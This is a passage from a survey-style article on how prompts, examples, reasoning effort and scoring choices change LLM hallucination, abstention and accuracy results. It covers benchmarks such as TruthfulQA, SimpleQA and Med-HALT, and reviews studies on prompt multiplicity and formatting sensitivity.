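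*Test-Time Scaling* found the same caution in GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the questions when told to answer only when sure. The study dropped the instruction for those two models and kept it for the other twelve. The same instruction can therefore make one model decline most questions and have no effect on another, so a comparison of models under it partly measures how each model responds to the instruction.

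These results test Kalai and colleagues' proposal only indirectly, because Zong and colleagues stated payoffs but no explicit target such as "more than 75% confident". The models therefore had to work out the target themselves. The results do show that an evaluator cannot set the confidence level at which these models answer just by announcing payoffs. Stating the scoring rule would still make a benchmark fairer, but researchers would have to check that a model responds to it.

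An evaluator can apply a confidence threshold outside the model by asking for an answer and a confidence level, then discarding answers below a cutoff. When both methods answered the same share of questions, 32.3% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with this method, compared with 35.5% with the prompt that included payoffs and principles. The two methods were about equal for Gemini, and the prompt did better for Llama 3 8B (51.5% wrong, compared with 57.1%).

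### Examples of abstaining

A prompt can also demonstrate abstention. The Head-to-Tail prompts did so with a question about an invented country, which looked nothing like the real questions. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used a more realistic example. They tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small chat model, on questions about who held a role or where someone was at a given time. Their four prompts all allowed "No Answer" and differed only in their examples:

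| Prompt | Example with an answer | Example answered "No Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | None | None |
| Positive | George Moorhouse's team from 1921 to 1923 | None |
| Negative | None | Josep Rull's place of detention from June 2019 to June 2020 |
| Contrastive | The Moorhouse question | The Rull question |

The negative prompt produced the most abstentions. The model declined more of both the unanswerable and the answerable questions. The one example made it more cautious but not much better at distinguishing between them.

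The contrastive prompt, which added an unanswered example to the answered one, had almost the same effect as the positive prompt. If chat models behave similarly when they answer from memory, the "unsure" example in Head-to-Tail may have done little to restrain ChatGPT when the prompt also included an answered in-domain example. But the positive example increased abstention on the easier half of the questions, so an answered example does not always make a model more likely to answer.

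The comparison with Head-to-Tail is loose because Zhou and colleagues supplied a passage with each question, and "No Answer" was correct when the passage contained no valid answer. That requires careful reading, whereas a closed-book model has to detect gaps in what it learned. AbstentionBench, a benchmark of whether models decline when they should, also focuses on questions that cannot be answered as posed, so a good score on it doesn't necessarily show that a model can detect those gaps.

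The effect of having too many abstentions among the examples is clearer in training. Zhou and colleagues trained the same small model by rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions. When 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, the trained model abstained on 351 of 2,866 easy test questions, and 123 of those abstentions were correct. When they raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

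The learned caution did not transfer well either. Before training, the model correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a reading test on other subjects. After training on the easy temporal questions, it declined 11. Caution transferred much better in ConfQA, where training on DBpedia questions alone also cut errors on SimpleQA and CRAG. The two studies differ in model size, training method and type of question, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

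### Reasoning effort changes how often a model answers

Many chat models now reason before they answer, and users can often choose how long they reason. Changing this setting can change how often a model attempts an answer, even when the prompt stays the same. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* tested 14 models from 2025 on 800 SimpleQA questions and two other sets, mostly with the instruction to answer only when sure.

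Turning reasoning on had quite different effects on three models that all received this instruction. These are their SimpleQA results:

| Model | Little or no reasoning: A / H / M | Short reasoning: A / H / M |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 / 24.5 / 55.4 | 41.4 / 14.9 / 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 / 29.1 / 58.3 | 22.4 / 48.1 / 29.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8 / 77.1 / 19.1 | 3.3 / 30.0 / 66.7 |

GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. A change in its willingness to answer could not alone produce both results, so reasoning must have helped it recall facts or reject bad answers. Gemini answered many more questions, but about two-thirds of the net added answers were wrong. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, but it replaced most of its errors with abstentions.

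Longer reasoning helped much less. From low to high effort, H on SimpleQA rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, with little or no gain in accuracy. As noted in the Head-to-Tail section, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had not attempted at low effort. On the two other sets, the share was above 85%.

The 95.0% figure shows where the new errors came from, which is different from the share of new attempts that failed. The totals suggest that most new attempts failed, because errors rose by 25 points while accuracy barely changed. ChatGPT did better with its in-domain example, with 38% to 54% of the net added answers correct. An example can give the model a hint about the question, whereas longer reasoning relies only on what the model already remembers.

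The reasoning texts suggest that the model's confidence became inflated as it reasoned, and not just that its threshold for answering was lower, although the study did not measure confidence directly. In one case, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and gave a wrong answer that it had withheld at low effort. Between those two statements, it wrote about checking a CV and a website that it could not open. Across its SimpleQA errors, the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort, after which the model kept returning to it.

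More computation can reduce errors by making a model abstain more often. Grok-3 mini made 4.4 points fewer errors on SimpleQA at high effort, mainly because it abstained more. Voting also reduced errors. Sampling 15 answers per question and keeping the most common one lowered GPT-5 mini's H by 8 points. On SimpleQA, 74% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions and the rest became correct answers. Separate attempts tend to disagree when the model is guessing, whereas a single long line of reasoning can lead it to commit to an answer.

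## TruthfulQA: a "zero-shot" test whose prompt contains examples

Whether abstaining helps a model's score depends on the benchmark. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. Its standard prompt is called "zero-shot" even though it contains six example questions and answers, which shows how loosely researchers label prompts.

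*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. It tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model has learned because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful on the test, probably because they had learned the myths better.

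### What "no comment" earns

Human judges score each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a refusal, an expression of doubt and a true but irrelevant remark all count. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. "I have no comment" normally counts as uninformative, but the judges rate it fully informative when nobody could know the answer, as with the winner of the 2032 presidential election.

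A model could be perfectly truthful by answering "no comment" every time, so Lin and colleagues also score how informative the answers are. Of the answers given by a person with internet access, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative.

In these scores, true and informative answers correspond roughly to A, false answers to H, and true but uninformative answers to M. The match for M is the loosest, because an answer such as "You smash a mirror" is true and uninformative but isn't an abstention.

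### Six examples in a zero-shot prompt

Lin and colleagues call a test zero-shot if the model gets no further training and the prompt contains no examples from TruthfulQA. The prompt can still include instructions and, in practice, examples from elsewhere.

TruthfulQA's default prompt, adapted from one of OpenAI's, has six trivia questions with answers. The questions ask about life expectancy in the United States, who was president in 1955, which party he belonged to, the square root of banana, how a telescope works, and where the 1992 Olympics took place. The answer to the banana question is "I have no comment". Like the Wernythedia question in Head-to-Tail, this example shows how to decline an impossible question rather than a difficult one.

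This prompt would be six-shot by the usual definition, which *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows. That study's "few-shot" prompts contain 100, 200 or 300 examples, so "few-shot" isn't a very precise label either.

### One model, six prompts

Lin and colleagues tried six prompts on the largest GPT-3, and all six meet their definition of zero-shot. The helpful prompt begins with an instruction to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, followed by the same six trivia examples. The harmful prompt has three examples answered as a conspiracy theorist would answer them. The chat and long-form prompts present the question as part of an online conversation or a blog post, and the empty prompt contains only the question.

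The paper reports the first two columns of percentages, and the other two follow from them:

| Prompt | True | True and informative (≈ A) | False (≈ H) | True but uninformative (≈ M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.5 | 10.9 | 87.5 | 1.6 |
| Default | 20.4 | 18.2 | 79.6 | 2.2 |
| Empty | 28.9 | 23.4 | 71.1 | 5.5 |
| Long-form | 35.7 | 24.0 | 64.3 | 11.7 |
| Chat | 47.5 | 23.3 | 52.5 | 24.2 |
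| Helpful | 58.1 | 21.4 | 41.9 | 36.7 |

The same model's "zero-shot" truthfulness could therefore be anywhere from 12.5% to 58.1%, depending on the prompt. Excluding the harmful prompt, truthfulness still varied by 38 points, but the share of answers that were both true and informative varied by only 6. Each of those shares has a sampling error of about ±3 points, so some of the 6-point spread could be chance. These five prompts mostly changed how often GPT-3 committed to an answer and had much less effect on how often it gave a correct one.

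The default and helpful prompts share all six examples, so comparing them best isolates the effect of the instruction. Adding the instruction raised truthfulness by 37.7 points, and 34.5 of those points (92%) came from true answers that gave no information. The banana example had little effect without the instruction, since only 2.2% of answers under the default prompt were true but uninformative.

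The helpful prompt still scores higher than the default prompt at any penalty λ, because it cut false answers sharply without lowering the number of correct ones. If GPT-3 had withheld the same number of answers at random, A would have fallen from 18% to about 12%. However, a model that never answered would outscore GPT-3 with the helpful prompt if λ were above about 0.5. The share of useful answers also rose only from 18% to 21%, though someone who looked only at the truthfulness column could conclude that it had nearly tripled.

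Some individual answers improved under the helpful prompt and others got worse. When asked for investments with no risk, GPT-3 recommended buying a house under the long-form prompt and declined to comment under the helpful one. When asked why it is dangerous to be an organ donor, GPT-3 gave an answer under the long-form prompt that the judges accepted, but under the helpful prompt it replied that you might die in the process.

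The conspiracy examples in the harmful prompt had a different effect. GPT-3 gave informative answers as often as it did under the default prompt (98% of the time), but more of them were false.

The default prompt's low score is partly a result of how Lin and colleagues built the test. For 437 of the questions, they tried drafts on GPT-3 with the default prompt and threw out those it consistently answered correctly. They didn't filter the other 380. On those 380, the default prompt's average truth score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.03 below the empty prompt's, compared with 0.07 below on the full set. The helpful prompt's lead over the default shrank proportionally less, from 0.38 on the full set to 0.31 on the unfiltered questions.

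In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) allowed for this sensitivity by running GPT-3 with both the default and the helpful prompt when they compared it with versions that could browse the web. The browsing models gave more true answers, and more answers that were both true and informative, than GPT-3 did with either prompt.

### Should the examples come from the test itself?

Lin and colleagues warn that they didn't design TruthfulQA as a few-shot test, and they suspect that few-shot scores would overstate how truthful a model is on real-world tasks. They don't explain why, but the questions are built around tempting wrong answers, and a few solved examples could reveal that pattern. A model might then avoid the popular answer in the rest of the prompt. Someone who asks a chatbot about cracking their knuckles gives it no such hint.

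*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) acknowledges that the test is meant to be zero-shot but puts five TruthfulQA questions in each prompt, drawn from a fifth of the dataset, and tests models on the rest. The examples help models answer multiple-choice questions in the required format. The study gave credit only for an exact match with the right letter, so a model that wrote out the correct answer in words would get none. Trivia questions in the same layout would also help with the format, without revealing that the popular answer is usually wrong.

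A more recent experiment suggests that examples can make a model more honest for reasons unrelated to their content. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gave Qwen3 32B TruthfulQA questions with truthful answers before asking it other questions. The model's answers became more honest, but they also improved notably when random chat came first instead. The benefit started to fall at 32 examples. Because the study measured honesty on other questions, it doesn't show how much TruthfulQA examples inflate scores on TruthfulQA itself.

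Training can give a model the same hint, with a longer-lasting effect. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives TruthfulQA results with zero-shot prompts, with few-shot prompts, and after training on human feedback. That training greatly improved the results, but OpenAI didn't check whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions.

### What "0-shot" means in evaluation software

Researchers often run TruthfulQA with shared software packages, which differ on whether they keep the six trivia examples in the prompt. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an influential public ranking of models, ran the Evaluation Harness, a software library from the non-profit EleutherAI, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. The leaderboard's description listed TruthfulQA as "0-shot". Clémentine's *added precision for truthfulqa 6 shot* then added a note that the Harness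 always puts six examples before the question, even when the user requests none.

Software in use in 2026 is no more consistent:

- EvalScope's *TruthfulQA* page gives "0-shot" as the default, but its sample prompt opens with the life-expectancy question. Even the shortest prompt has 826 characters, which leaves room for all six examples, so they are probably all there.
- Inspect Evals' *TruthfulQA* page shows a prompt with the same test question and almost the same instruction, but no examples.
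- Aleph Alpha's *Source code for eval_framework.tasks.benchmarks.truthfulqa* includes the six examples but adds only as many as the user requests, so "0-shot" means none. It adds them in their original order, and the banana question comes fourth, so a three-shot run never shows the model declining.

Other papers describe their prompts differently. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) prints the helpful instruction with the six trivia examples and calls this few-shot prompting, although Lin and colleagues would call it zero-shot. *GRATH* (2024) generates training data using six "primer examples from TruthfulQA", which are probably the trivia examples, although the phrase suggests test questions. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a 10-shot score. The default prompt has only six examples, so at least four of the ten came from somewhere else, and the label doesn't show whether that was TruthfulQA.

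The names of the scores cause similar confusion. In *what kind of task does TruthfulQA eval?*, a discussion that paopao0226 started, users had to work out from matching numbers that the leaderboard was reporting MC2, a multiple-choice score. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines MC2 as the share of probability a model gives to the true answers. *Quantized but Deceptive?* defines it as the share of questions on which the true answers together get more probability than the false ones. A model that gave 60% of the probability to true answers on every question would score 60% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

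The usual multiple-choice versions also have no option to abstain, so a model can't raise its score by declining to comment. Aleph Alpha offers a variant that adds the option "I do not know", which earns no points. Its prompt includes a warning that points may be deducted for mistakes, but not how many.

### How researchers regard the test now

TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One weakness is that several wrong options may paraphrase each other, so the right answer stands out. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* updated the benchmark with a version that has one right and one wrong option per question.

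They concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much, partly because nearly all models scored higher on the new version. That is weak evidence, because guessing earns 50% with the new version's two options and only about 20% with five. The high correlation between models' scores on the two versions is stronger evidence. They also report that the most capable models now often score highest, which reverses the 2021 pattern. A high score therefore partly reflects general ability.

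Bang and colleagues argue that TruthfulQA is saturated because its questions have entered training data, that some of its reference answers are wrong, and that its metrics penalise models too heavily. They also object to its use as a hallucination benchmark because it doesn't measure hallucination in their narrower sense. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) describes a manual review that found missing and outdated answers and led to changes in 238 of the 817 entries, or 29%.

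Many researchers use it anyway. *TriEval* (2026) calls it one of the most reliable benchmarks for factual accuracy, and *CHORD* (2026) treats it as a direct test of factual hallucination. *TRACESTEER* (2026) includes a prompt that uses TruthfulQA's own questions and best answers as examples, which Lin and colleagues advised against. The Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry, *TruthfulQA-MC*, lists the test as not saturated, but it covers 150 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The test may still distinguish those older models even if it no longer distinguishes the best current ones.

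## Stable averages that hide changing answers

The Head-to-Tail totals do not show which answers changed between prompts. Accuracy (A) can stay the same while a model changes its answers to many of the questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) counted these changes question by question. They use "prompt multiplicity" for prompts that have similar accuracy but lead to different individual answers.

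The idea comes from research on prediction models that are about equally accurate but give different predictions for some people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes a model that performed within 1% of the baseline but gave the opposite prediction for 17% of individuals.

### Sixteen models and eight benchmarks

The 16 models come from six families (GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Bloom, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OPT) and have 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Thirteen are base models, and only three are chat models.

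All eight benchmarks are multiple choice, and the model never writes a reply. As in Wu and colleagues' 100-option test, the option that the model finds likeliest counts as its answer. For an option of T tokens, Ganesh and colleagues use

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token)),

where a lower value means a likelier option. Dividing by T stops short options from winning just because they have fewer tokens. Where the prompt lists the options, as in the medical benchmark *Med-HALT* (2023), they compare only the labels, such as "B". The model cannot abstain, so the hallucination rate (H) is simply 100% − A.

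What counts as a different prompt depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | What changes between prompts | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of the six trivia examples | 50 |
| Med-HALT, HotpotQA | Order of the answer options | 20 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (continuing a Wikipedia text) | Wording, through automatic paraphrases | 10 |
| CommonsenseQA, FEVER, TrueFalse | Which 16 examples appear | 50 |
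| TriviaQA-Indic (English part) | Which 8 examples appear | 50 |

These details come from the paper's appendix. The main text describes some of the variations differently, for example as reordered options for CommonsenseQA. Ganesh and colleagues did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. For TrueFalse and TriviaQA-Indic, they drew the examples from the test questions, so the examples in a prompt could occasionally include the question being tested.

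### Ambiguity and self-consistency

Ambiguity is the share of questions whose answer changes under at least one of the prompts. For n questions,

α = (1/n) × Σₖ max 1[answer to k under prompt i ≠ answer to k under prompt j],

where the maximum runs over all pairs of prompts. Each question adds 1 if any two prompts produce different answers and 0 if none do.

Self-consistency describes a single question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer. With r prompts, of which c produce a given answer, it equals

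SC = Σ c(c − 1) / (r(r − 1)),

summed over the different answers. This version never pairs a prompt with itself, which the written definition leaves open but which fits the example scores in the paper.

Here is a constructed example with five questions and four prompts, which form six pairs:

| Question (right answer) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | A | A | A | A | 1 |
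| 2 (B) | C | C | C | C | 1 |
| 3 (B) | B | B | D | D | 0.33 |
| 4 (A) | C | C | A | C | 0.5 |
| 5 (D) | A | B | C | D | 0 |

The model answers two of the five questions correctly under every prompt, so accuracy stays at 40%. But the answers to three of the questions change from prompt to prompt, which makes the ambiguity 60%, and there is only one question that the model always answers correctly.

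Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as consistent if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. By that threshold, question 1 is consistently right, question 2 is consistently wrong, and the other three depend on the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues call this last class "randomness" and put a question in it even if the benchmark's default prompt produces the right answer. The word is a little misleading, because a model can change its answer in a regular way, for instance by favouring whichever option comes first.

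With four prompts, only unanimous answers pass the cut-off. With 20 prompts, a question passes even if two of them produce a different answer, and with 50 prompts, even if five do (SC = 0.82). A question can therefore add to the ambiguity and still count as consistent. Changing the cut-off to 0.7 or 0.9 moved questions between the classes but did not change the researchers' main conclusions.

### Two models with the same accuracy

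Two chat models show on Med-HALT how much an average can conceal. The ± figures are standard deviations across the 20 option orders:

| Model | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.84% ± 0.42 | 60.54% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.55% ± 0.23 | 31.03% |

(In their text, Ganesh and colleagues attach the 0.23 to Llama 2 13B Chat, but in their table it belongs to Llama 3 8B Instruct.)

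Reordering the options changed Llama 2's answer to about twice as many questions, although both models' accuracy barely moved. Across all 16 models, ambiguity on Med-HALT ranged from 31% to 70% and exceeded 50% for ten of them.

Averages can stay this steady because gains and losses cancel over many questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and on 6,000 of them a model has an independent 25% chance of being right under each prompt. The number it gets right has a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 34 questions, which is 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. On a benchmark of 100 questions with the same proportions, the standard deviation would be over 3 points. A small spread in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that individual answers are stable, especially on a large benchmark.

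Ganesh and colleagues argue that inconsistent errors and repeated errors do different kinds of harm. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, the base version of Llama 3 8B changed its choice of drug when the options moved, which could confuse a doctor or let someone pick the answer they prefer. The Instruct version chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, every time, so asking again in another order would not have revealed the mistake.

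### Repeated mistakes on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, most errors were of the repeated kind. Ambiguity was between 14% and 23%, even though accuracy was only 20% to 39%. The published figures also set a minimum for the share of questions that received the same wrong answer under every prompt. A model's answer never changes on 100% − α of the questions, and it can't be right on more than A of those, so

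share always answered with the same error ≥ 100% − α − A.

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gives 100 − 17.1 − 39.3, or about 44% of all questions, which is 72% of its errors. For each of the 16 models, at least two-thirds of the errors on TruthfulQA were the same under all 50 orders.

That fits a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat, although the reference answer is Claudette Colvin. But its answer to who won the 2032 US presidential election switched between "I have no comment" and Donald Trump. Some of the consistent answers counted as errors are also debatable. One answer listed Enrico Fermi, who became a US citizen, among Americans with a Nobel Prize in Physics.

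Ganesh and colleagues contrast this with Med-HALT, where they find much more randomness. The contrast holds for Llama 2 13B Chat, which gave the same wrong answer every time for at most 61% of its Med-HALT errors. It is weaker for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the same formula puts that share at 53% or more.

The TruthfulQA test reordered six unrelated trivia examples, which left the question and its answers unchanged, while the Med-HALT test reordered the answer options, which changed the letter of each answer. A model that always chose "A" would therefore have almost total ambiguity on Med-HALT, whatever it knew about medicine. Rewording questions seems to cause less disruption than reordering options. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15–30% of multiple-choice questions received at least two different answers across six wordings.

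On both benchmarks, the share of questions that models answered consistently right was about 15–20%, well below their typical accuracy of 25–30%.

### Do hallucination detectors find errors or instability?

Many tools for detecting hallucinations rely on signs of uncertainty, so they may miss an error that a model repeats confidently. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection scores: the perplexity of the chosen option, how evenly the model spreads probability over the options, how similar its internal representations are with and without the answer, and how likely it is to reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

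For each model, they averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They did the same for consistent and prompt-dependent answers. Each comparison had 12 tests, one for each of the four scores on each of the three benchmarks. At the 5% significance level, the scores differed between consistent and prompt-dependent answers in 11 tests and between right and wrong answers in six.

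The researchers' conclusion that these methods detect consistency rather than correctness is too strong. Half of the correctness tests were positive, and in two cases the evidence was stronger for correctness than for consistency. The tests also compare only averages, which cannot show how well a score sorts individual answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the sorting directly on free-text answers. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original reply. One detector they tested, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies between samples. They scored it by the probability that a random wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Across four models and two question sets, it scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent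 ones.

This failure is partly inherent to semantic entropy, which has nothing to detect when every sample agrees. Detectors trained on a model's internal activations did better on the self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75–0.86 when tested on the kind of questions they were trained on. A second model can also help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B got consistently wrong. However, Tan and colleagues resampled a single prompt without rewording it, so the errors they found to be consistent might change under another prompt.

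Kim and colleagues did use rewordings, and got mixed results. They separated persistent errors, which no prompt or sampling setting corrected, from recoverable ones. They call the persistent errors confabulations, a word that other researchers use for random errors. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed the two kinds about equally often, 34% and 36% of the time. A gap appeared only when some of the prompts used to sort the errors invited the model to say "I don't know". The detectors then missed 50% of the remaining persistent errors and 36% of the others.

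Retrieval, which supplies the model with documents, can add its own instability. When Ganesh and colleagues gave the models Wikipedia passages, more answers became consistently right, but some consistent errors became prompt-dependent. A paraphrase can change which passage the search returns. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, the retrieved document changed with the wording for 27% of the questions the model consistently answered correctly and 73% of the prompt-dependent ones. The link was much weaker on FEVER, where the figures were 88% and 93%.

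### What the ambiguity figures leave out

Ambiguity can't fall as researchers add prompts, because one changed answer is enough to count a question as ambiguous, and later prompts can't reverse that. Suppose a model gives its usual answer under 98% of prompts and one particular other answer under the remaining 2%, independently each time. The chance that its answer changes at least once is 8% with 4 prompts, 18% with 10, 33% with 20 and 64% with 50. Its expected self-consistency is 0.96 in every case. Ambiguity measured with 50 prompts therefore can't be compared directly with ambiguity measured with 10 or 20.

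The growth may slow quickly in practice. Kim and colleagues also label an error persistent only if there are no exceptions, and labels based on about ten paraphrases already agreed well with those based on 30.

Much of the instability also comes from models that could barely do the task. On TrueFalse, where a guess is right half the time, eight of the older models scored between 49% and 54%, and their ambiguity was 98–100%. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 93% with an ambiguity of 13%. But a model can give stable answers without knowing which claims are true. Bloom 7.1B had an ambiguity of only 0.6% on FEVER, but its accuracy was 50.03%, probably because it gave nearly every claim the same verdict.

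The averages are not always stable either. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on FEVER was 57% with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the choice of examples greatly affected even the overall score.

Forced choices may also exaggerate the effect. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant or rude word to each question and limited the model's answer to a single token. Accuracy fell for most of the seven models, which included GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. But the study compared average accuracy, so individual answers may still have changed.

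### Free-text answers and abstention

Ganesh and colleagues left free-text answers to future work because a second model would have to grade them, which could add inconsistencies. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested free-text answers from 13 models. They had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and discarded paraphrases that were too similar to the original or changed its meaning. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 97–98% of the factual pairs they reviewed. The models answered without random sampling, and four of them also graded the replies, using SimpleQA's three grades.

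| Questions | Model | A, original wording | A, average over wordings | Right under every wording | Questions with mixed grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 29.7% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 33.8% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 39.8% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 21.0% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 28.3% |

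The main result also holds for larger models and open answers. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA changed by less than a percentage point, but it answered only 25% of the questions correctly under every wording. Its average stayed stable because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. Judged by the most common grade across paraphrases, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had originally answered correctly (4.3% of all questions) and gained 7.2% of the others (4.4% of all questions).

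The figures in the last column of the table may be too low. Faghih and colleagues also give the rate of mixed grades separately for questions the model originally got right and for the rest. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, those two rates imply an overall rate of 39%, not the 29.7% in the table. The column also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because both receive the same grade.

When models can abstain, accuracy can look steady while H and the abstention rate (M) change. GPT-3.5's average accuracy on SimpleQA across the paraphrases was only 2 points lower than with the original wording, but its H fell from 36.5% to 27.8% and its M rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. GPT-4o's H fell from 24.4% to 19.1%. Rewording made both models answer less often, which a multiple-choice test could not have shown.

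The free-text results give less support to the idea that errors on TruthfulQA are consistent. Of the questions GPT-4.1 did not originally get right, 54% received mixed grades, compared with 23% of those it did get right. The first group has fewer than 100 questions and includes abstentions as well as errors. Still, a model that repeats a mistake across 50 orders of the same trivia examples may not repeat it when the question itself is reworded.

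Answers vary somewhat even when the wording stays the same. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), correctness changed between repeated runs of the same wording in 0.2–4.9% of cases, even without random sampling. Rewording has an effect beyond this noise. With sampling on, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The share of questions with at least one right answer in five attempts was also 1.1–9.7 percentage points higher when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one.

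Larger models tend to answer paraphrased questions more consistently, but reasoning helps less reliably. Faghih and colleagues report that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent on average across factual and mathematical questions. On SimpleQA, however, it made the 8B, 14B and 32B versions less consistent. For the 32B version, the most common grade across paraphrases differed from the grade for the original wording on 15% of questions without reasoning and 21% with it. All three versions became more consistent on TruthfulQA.

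Persistent errors may also be less fixed than they seem when models aren't invited to express uncertainty. When every prompt asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions that Kim and colleagues' models had originally answered wrongly had persistent errors, and 2% drew an uncertain reply. When the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the shares became 4% and 32%. This shift overstates how readily the models abstained, because a question counted as uncertain if even one reply expressed uncertainty and none was right.

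## How far wording, format and the grader move scores

A change in accuracy between two prompts may come from the model or from the scoring. If the reference answer is "20th century" and the scoring program accepts only that exact text, a prompt that leads the model to write "twentieth century" lowers the model's score even though the answer is right. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring.

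### Colons, capitals and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much trivial formatting matters. Their method, FormatSpread, keeps a prompt's words and varies only features such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the example questions fixed.

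The spread, or gap in accuracy between the best and worst format, had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B. In one task, where the answer is one of four kinds of stereotype, replacing two colons with spaces raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 4% to 83%. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats and a maximum of 56.

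Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared the models within two pairs. When one model led by at least two points, switching the format gave the other a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions for 25 tasks, and annotators discarded the faulty paraphrases, leaving about 175 to 240 per task. The full study covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. In a task that asked for a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

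Kendall's W is 1 if every paraphrase puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have little in common. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. On 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. The most different pair of rankings would differ partly by chance, because a task with 240 paraphrases has 28,680 pairs and each paraphrase was tried on only 100 questions.

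Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many prompts and summarizing the scores in a way that fits the purpose. A developer who will use one fixed prompt needs the best prompt's score, while someone comparing models in general needs the average. The two can differ greatly, as on a rhyming task where Vicuna 13B scored 74% with its best paraphrase but averaged 15%.

Some of these results look more like scoring failures than failures of ability. GPT-3.5 got 4% right when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would get about 50%, so either GPT-3.5 reliably picked the shorter word or the scoring script didn't recognise its answers. Mizrahi and colleagues used the benchmark's own script for these tasks and exact text matching for the others, which they describe as somewhat strict but fair.

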